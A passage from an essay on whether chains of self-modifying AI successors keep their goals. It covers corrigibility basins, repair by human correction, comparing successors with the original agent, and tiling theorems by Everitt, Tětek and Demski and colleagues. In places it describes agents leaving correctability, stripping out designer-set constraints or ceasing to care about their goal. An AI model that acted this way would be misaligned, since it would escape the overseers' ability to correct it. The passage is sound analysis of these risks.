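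This is the tendency to return to the intended purpose that the third commenter of 2013 thought would be needed. It also addresses the difficulty about the two designers, because the overseers still remember the goal when an agent goes wrong.

A chain can still leave a basin. Suppose an agent's deviation from perfect corrigibility is a number, and the agent stops accepting correction if that number goes above 1 or below −1. Each successor inherits half of its parent's deviation and adds a random error of its own. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chain leaves the basin about once in 10^17 generations. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it leaves about once in 70,000. A basin makes a chain far safer, but leaving it is an irrecoverable failure, so the rate at which chains leave is a δ and compounds like any other.

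The size of the steps also matters. Many small errors do no lasting harm if they stay inside the basin, but one rare jump out of it does. Rewriting the part of an agent that decides whether to listen to people is the change most likely to cause such a jump.

Yudkowsky doubts that the basin exists in the form Christiano describes. He has argued that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, because an agent can rarely achieve its goal after someone has switched it off or given it a different one. On this view, a more capable successor is more likely to notice that accepting correction interferes with its goal, so successors tend to move out of the basin. Christiano replies that if an agent wants to do what its overseer would prefer, being corrected serves its goal. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether designers can give an agent that preference, which calculations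 about chains of successors don't settle.

Human correction is also slow. Suppose an agent makes a million changes a day and people take 30 days on average to notice and fix a lost goal. The repair rate *r* is then one in 30 million per step. For trust to settle at 99 per cent, the break rate has to be below about one in three billion. Without repair, a chain of a billion steps needs a break rate below one in 100 billion, so repair raises the limit only some 30 times. Repair helps more in longer chains, because the limit with repair doesn't depend on the number of steps. An agent that waited for people to review its changes would have a much higher *r* but would improve more slowly.

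### Checking against the original

Another way to keep a record of the goal is to keep the first agent and compare every generation with it. In an ordinary chain, each agent compares its successor with itself, so an off-goal agent will approve an off-goal successor that agrees with it. Comparison with the first agent reveals the disagreement each time.

Suppose one step in a hundred produces an off-goal successor, and a comparison catches nine out of ten of them. If each agent compares its successor only with itself, the chain loses its goal at a rate of one in 1,000 per step and has a half-life of 693 steps. If every generation faces a fresh comparison with the original, and the chain goes back to the original whenever a generation fails, the break rate is still 0.001 but the repair rate is 0.9, so trust settles at 99.9 per cent.

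But the comparison may have blind spots, and repeating it doesn't fix them. If one flaw in 100 is of a kind the original can't detect, the chain permanently loses its goal at a rate of one in 10,000 per step, a half-life of about 6,900 steps. The blind spots may also grow, because the original is the least capable agent in the chain and, by the Vingean principle, can't predict what a much smarter descendant will do. The original may also describe its goal crudely. If its goal is to keep people healthy, its descendants might understand health much better than it did, and it could mistake their improvements for a loss of the goal.

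Checking against the original requires some part of the system to stay the same while everything else changes. Yampolskiy asks whether self-improving software needs such a part, perhaps containing its goals or its verification module. He compares these parts to stretches of DNA that remain nearly identical across related species. He also expects that a system will likely remove constraints its designers programmed into it as it grows smarter and more rational.

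Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected to "hard-wired" goals for a related reason. They wanted goal preservation to follow from the reasoning an agent applies to all its actions, which is the aim of the self-reproducing designs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A goal that lasts only because the agent can't edit one section of its code has the same weakness as the special rule for self-modification that Yudkowsky rejected, since it doesn't cover a new machine the agent builds elsewhere. Even inside the agent, a fixed description of a goal does little good if a successor rewrites the code that interprets it.

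This is a serious objection to using a fixed original as a substitute for an agent that wants to keep its goal. It has less force when the agent wants to keep its goal but is prone to mistakes. Such an agent has good reason to preserve an unaltered copy of its ancestor, consult it before every important change, and install the same check in any machine it builds. These checks raise the repair rate for accidental errors. If an agent has stopped caring about the goal, the comparison works only if someone else runs it and still has the power to act on the result.

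## When each successor is slightly worse instead of broken

Even when they allow for repairs, the calculations so far treat every successor as either on goal or off it. But many changes are smaller. A successor may distort its parent's goal slightly, or keep the goal exactly and pursue it a little less well.

Suppose an agent wants to plant trees and plants 1,000 a day. A cost of 0.1 per cent per step could mean three different things:

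- Each successor has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing the goal and planting nothing. After 1,000 steps, 37 per cent of chains still plant 1,000 trees a day and the rest plant none, for an average of 368.
- Each successor plants 0.1 per cent fewer trees than its parent. After 1,000 steps, every chain plants 368 trees a day.
- Each successor plants one tree a day fewer than its parent. After 1,000 steps, every chain plants none.

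Replacing sudden failure with gradual loss therefore doesn't slow the decay on average, and losing a fixed amount at each step uses up the value faster than a fixed probability of failure does.

Gradual loss changes what a guarantee means. Let ε_k now be the largest loss that step *k* can cause, measured by the first agent's goal. The total loss after *n* steps is then at most ε_1 + … + ε_n, however the losses are related. If these maximum losses add up to five trees a day over all steps, every chain plants at least 995 trees a day forever. By contrast, if failure probabilities add up to 0.5 per cent, about one chain in 200 may end up planting nothing.

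Gains in capability can outweigh the losses from a distorted goal. Suppose each successor plants 0.1 per cent fewer trees because its goal is distorted, but 1 per cent more because it is more capable. After 1,000 steps, the chain plants about 7.7 million trees a day, so its first agent would prefer these distorted successors to perfect copies of itself. A chain with the same growth and a one-in-1,000 chance of sudden failure at each step has the same average, but 63 per cent of such chains plant nothing. An agent that cares only about the average number of trees would continue in both cases, even though the chain that can fail suddenly is almost certain to lose the goal eventually. Professor Quirrell's game is similarly tempting, because doubling the score raises its average whenever the risk of self-destruction is below one half.

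### A perfect maximiser loses nothing

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if its future versions pursue it too. Everitt and colleagues proved a formal version in 2016, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) generalised it.

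According to the 2016 theorem, the option to self-modify is harmless to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, provided the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its present goal. A tree planter that ignored the consequences might accept a faster program without noticing that the new program plants no trees. One that judged the future by whatever goal it would have by then could adopt the goal of planting no trees and conclude that it had fully achieved its goal.

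A perfect maximiser chooses a successor as it chooses any other action, by how well it expects the choice to serve its present goal. It can always keep its current program, so it never picks a successor it expects to do worse. The successor therefore also acts perfectly for that goal in every situation the first agent considers possible, and the same reasoning applies to the next successor.

Tětek and colleagues pointed out that the theorem holds only with probability 1, not in every situation as Everitt and colleagues had stated. An agent might pick a successor that would behave terribly after an event the agent considers impossible, since this doesn't lower the agent's expected utility.

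### Four ways to fall short of perfection

Perfect choices and perfect knowledge are probably unattainable in any complex environment, so Tětek and colleagues studied agents that are only nearly perfect. At each step of their model, an agent chooses an action and a *policy* for the next step, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. It then receives a perception and earns utility between 0 and 1. The agent can switch to almost any policy, nobody outside can correct it, and self-modification itself brings no reward or penalty.

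The agent also *discounts* the future. Utility *t* steps away counts γ^t times as much as utility now, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. If γ is 0.99, utility 69 steps away counts half as much. An agent that earned the maximum utility of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

The table shows the most that each of four imperfect agents can lose at different times, out of a possible 100. The loss is how much less the agent will earn from that step on than it still could have.

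| Imperfection | Example | Step 1 | Step 301 | Step 701 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | First agent's total is within 0.1 of the best | 0.1 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Inaccurate goal | Utility is wrong by up to 0.0005 per step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inaccurate beliefs | Probabilities are wrong by up to 1 percentage point | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Too much impatience | γ is 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

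Only the loss from imperfect choices can grow from one successor to the next. Agents whose goal, beliefs or discount factor is inaccurate still choose perfectly by their own standards, so the theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to them, and each passes on its inaccuracy without making it worse. The error enters once and every successor shares it, like doubt about the axioms in a chain of proofs.

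A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. Tětek and colleagues construct an example in which an agent earns 1 per step until a disaster permanently ends its income. One action carries no risk of disaster and the other carries a risk of 2 per cent per step. The agent believes that both carry 1 per cent, so it has no reason to prefer the safe action and may always take the risky one. If it does, it earns about 33 of the possible 100 on average, because the risk compounds as in the compounding argument, with an ε of 2 per cent.

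In this example, even a perfect agent could earn nothing more after the disaster, so the agent's loss from then on is zero. The constant limits in the table therefore show that the agent doesn't get worse at using whatever opportunities remain, but they don't rule out accumulating damage to the world.

### Where the exponential growth comes from

For imperfect choices, the possible loss at step *t* is the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and the maximum total, 1/(1 − γ). This grows exponentially until everything is lost, which looks like a compounding argument for gradual loss. The proof shows that it is something else:

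1. The first agent's policy, including all its plans for self-modification, is within ε of the best by the first agent's own calculation.
2. Suppose the successor at step *t* will lose an amount δ from then on. Seen from step 1, that loss counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ.
3. This can't exceed ε, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1).

In the example with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.27 at step 101, 15 at step 501 and the full 100 from step 689 onwards. An agent can come close to this limit by choosing successors that do perfect work for 688 steps and then stay idle forever. Discounted to the first step, the loss from that idleness is only 0.099, so the first agent counts as nearly perfect.

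The loss in this chain comes from a single error by the first agent and doesn't compound from one generation to the next. The error is small by that agent's own standards, but the loss looks larger to later observers because they don't discount their own time. Without discounting, the same argument over a fixed number of steps shows that the loss at every step is at most ε. Tětek and colleagues leave the undiscounted case for future work.

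The undiscounted limit can still allow a lot of damage late in a chain. If the chain runs for a billion steps and the first agent's policy achieves a total within 0.1 per cent of the best possible, its successors could waste the last million steps.

The growth also requires later agents to be less careful than the first. Suppose instead that every agent in the chain, judged from its own step, makes a choice within ε of the best. Its successors' errors count for less and less in its own calculation, so the total loss from that step on is at most

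ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 10 out of 100 at every step, however long the chain is. So the first agent needs successors that keep its standard of care, not just ones whose failures are too far in the future to matter to it.

Tětek and colleagues note that the growing loss needn't concern anyone who cares only about discounted utility, since the first agent loses at most ε by that standard. It is a serious problem for people who care about the distant future and discount only because planning further ahead takes too much computation. Tětek and colleagues stress that their analysis is worst-case and that actual agents may deteriorate much more slowly.

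A successor can also fail suddenly even when its average loss is small. In a variation on one of their examples, an event has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening after the first step, and the first agent picks a successor that will never earn anything again if the event happens. The expected loss is about 0.099, so an agent with ε = 0.1 may accept this successor, even though one chain in 1,000 loses everything straight away. For gradual loss to be less dangerous than sudden failure, ε has to limit the loss in every case, not only on average.

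### Agents that do not prefer to modify themselves

Tiling results concern successors that keep their parent's standards. The 2025 results by Demski and colleagues cover updateless agents, which have one fewer reason to want to change their later selves.

Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10. An ordinary agent would refuse at that point, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays anyway and doesn't need the rewrite.

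All the theorems assume some form of *fairness*, meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does, not on how it thinks. Without this assumption, an agent could do worse because it left itself unchanged.

The first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. A robot that would rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to solder and then act as the rewired robot would. By fairness, both policies do equally well, so the robot never strictly prefers the policy that rewires it. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one.

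The second theorem covers an agent that makes one choice at a time and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, earning $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, although it would do better by forcing itself to press green both times. The theorem assumes such failures don't arise. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

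The third theorem derives that trust from what the agent knows about its own decision rule. Let *M* be a self-modification that looks from outside like the ordinary action *a* and forces the later choice *b*. The proof compares *M* with leaving the later choice alone:

1. *M* is worth exactly as much as doing *a* when the later self chooses *b* anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
2. Doing *a* and later *b* is worth at most as much as the best ordinary action now combined with the best later choice.
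3. The agent expects that if its later self searches for the choice that is best in this combination, the result will be at least as good as the actual best. Demski and colleagues call this assumption *Faith in Joint Argmax*.
4. The later choice that is best in combination with the best present action is also the one that looks best to the later self on its own.
5. The agent knows that its later self follows this decision rule, so leaving it alone already gives that result.

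*M* is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. The agent never has to know which choice its later self will make, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. But step 3 requires the agent to know how good that choice will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the strength of your next chess move before you know the move. They consider this requirement almost a violation of the principle.

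The theorem also assumes that each self-modification changes only one later choice and can't force another self-modification. It therefore doesn't cover successors that rewrite their own successors, which are what make long chains difficult. Demski and colleagues expect that a stronger theorem could relax this assumption but not remove it for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

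Even when all the assumptions hold, the proof shows only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself. If modifying and not modifying seem equally good, it may do either. The proof also works for any utility function, so it doesn't show that the agent's goal is a good one.

### When an agent underrates its successor

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about the search for tiling results, asked how much the Löbian obstacle matters and suggested studying systems whose top level never changes, which might be easier to prove safe. Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach and moved to probabilities because probabilistic tiling results seemed strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thought that maximising expected value described agents better than proving every action safe. He preferred to prove safety properties of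 a whole system, show that they tile under reasonable assumptions, and check what happens when those assumptions are slightly false. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to be useful for cooperation between agents.

Moving to probabilities creates new problems. An updateless agent judges every policy by its starting beliefs, and Demski acknowledges in *Coherent Care* that having to supply those beliefs is a real drawback. Demski and colleagues want to build on logical inductors, whose early probabilities are unreliable, so the policy that looks best at the start may be a poor choice. They sketch conditions that might make such an agent use what it learns later, but have not yet proved a tiling theorem for it.

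*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a note on the personal website of a mathematics PhD student who goes by Ed, examines what happens when step 3 is slightly false. Suppose an agent's later self will make a choice worth 0.8, but the agent expects only 0.75. It will prefer a self-modification that forces a choice worth 0.76, and lose 0.04. In general, if the agent underrates its later self by at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better to it than the best ordinary action. The error enters the proof only at step 3, and the remaining steps don't enlarge it. Ed also shows that if steps 4 and 5 are only approximately true, their errors add to this one.

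This is reassuring for a single decision, but over a chain, each agent might accept a change that leaves it up to ε worse off, so the errors have to shrink. Ed argues that, for an agent that repeatedly faces the same choices and learns from the rewards, the average error per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The argument builds on a theory of bounded reasoners that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023.

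The total error can grow without limit even if the average error per round approaches zero. Suppose the error in round *t* is 1/t points, a schedule that fails the summability test, and the first agent has 10 points to lose. After 12,367 rounds the average error is only 0.0008 points, but the errors add up to 10. If each error is a permanent loss, the chain has lost all 10 points.

An agent's average error can approach zero even if its individual errors never shrink. It could make an error of the full 10 points in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million rounds it would have made seven such errors, for an average of 0.00007 points per round. That is an excellent record for an agent that repeats a task and can start afresh each time, but the first such error could end a chain of successors.

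The theorem needs further conditions. In one version, the probabilities of the agent's choices on different occasions have to be independent. Another version drops this condition, but the agent has to try every combination of choices infinitely often, though more and more rarely. Ed points out that the agent can do this without irreversibly modifying itself, because it can take the lookalike action and then make the choice that the modification would have forced. But ordinary actions can be irreversible too, and an agent can't keep trying an action that destroys it.
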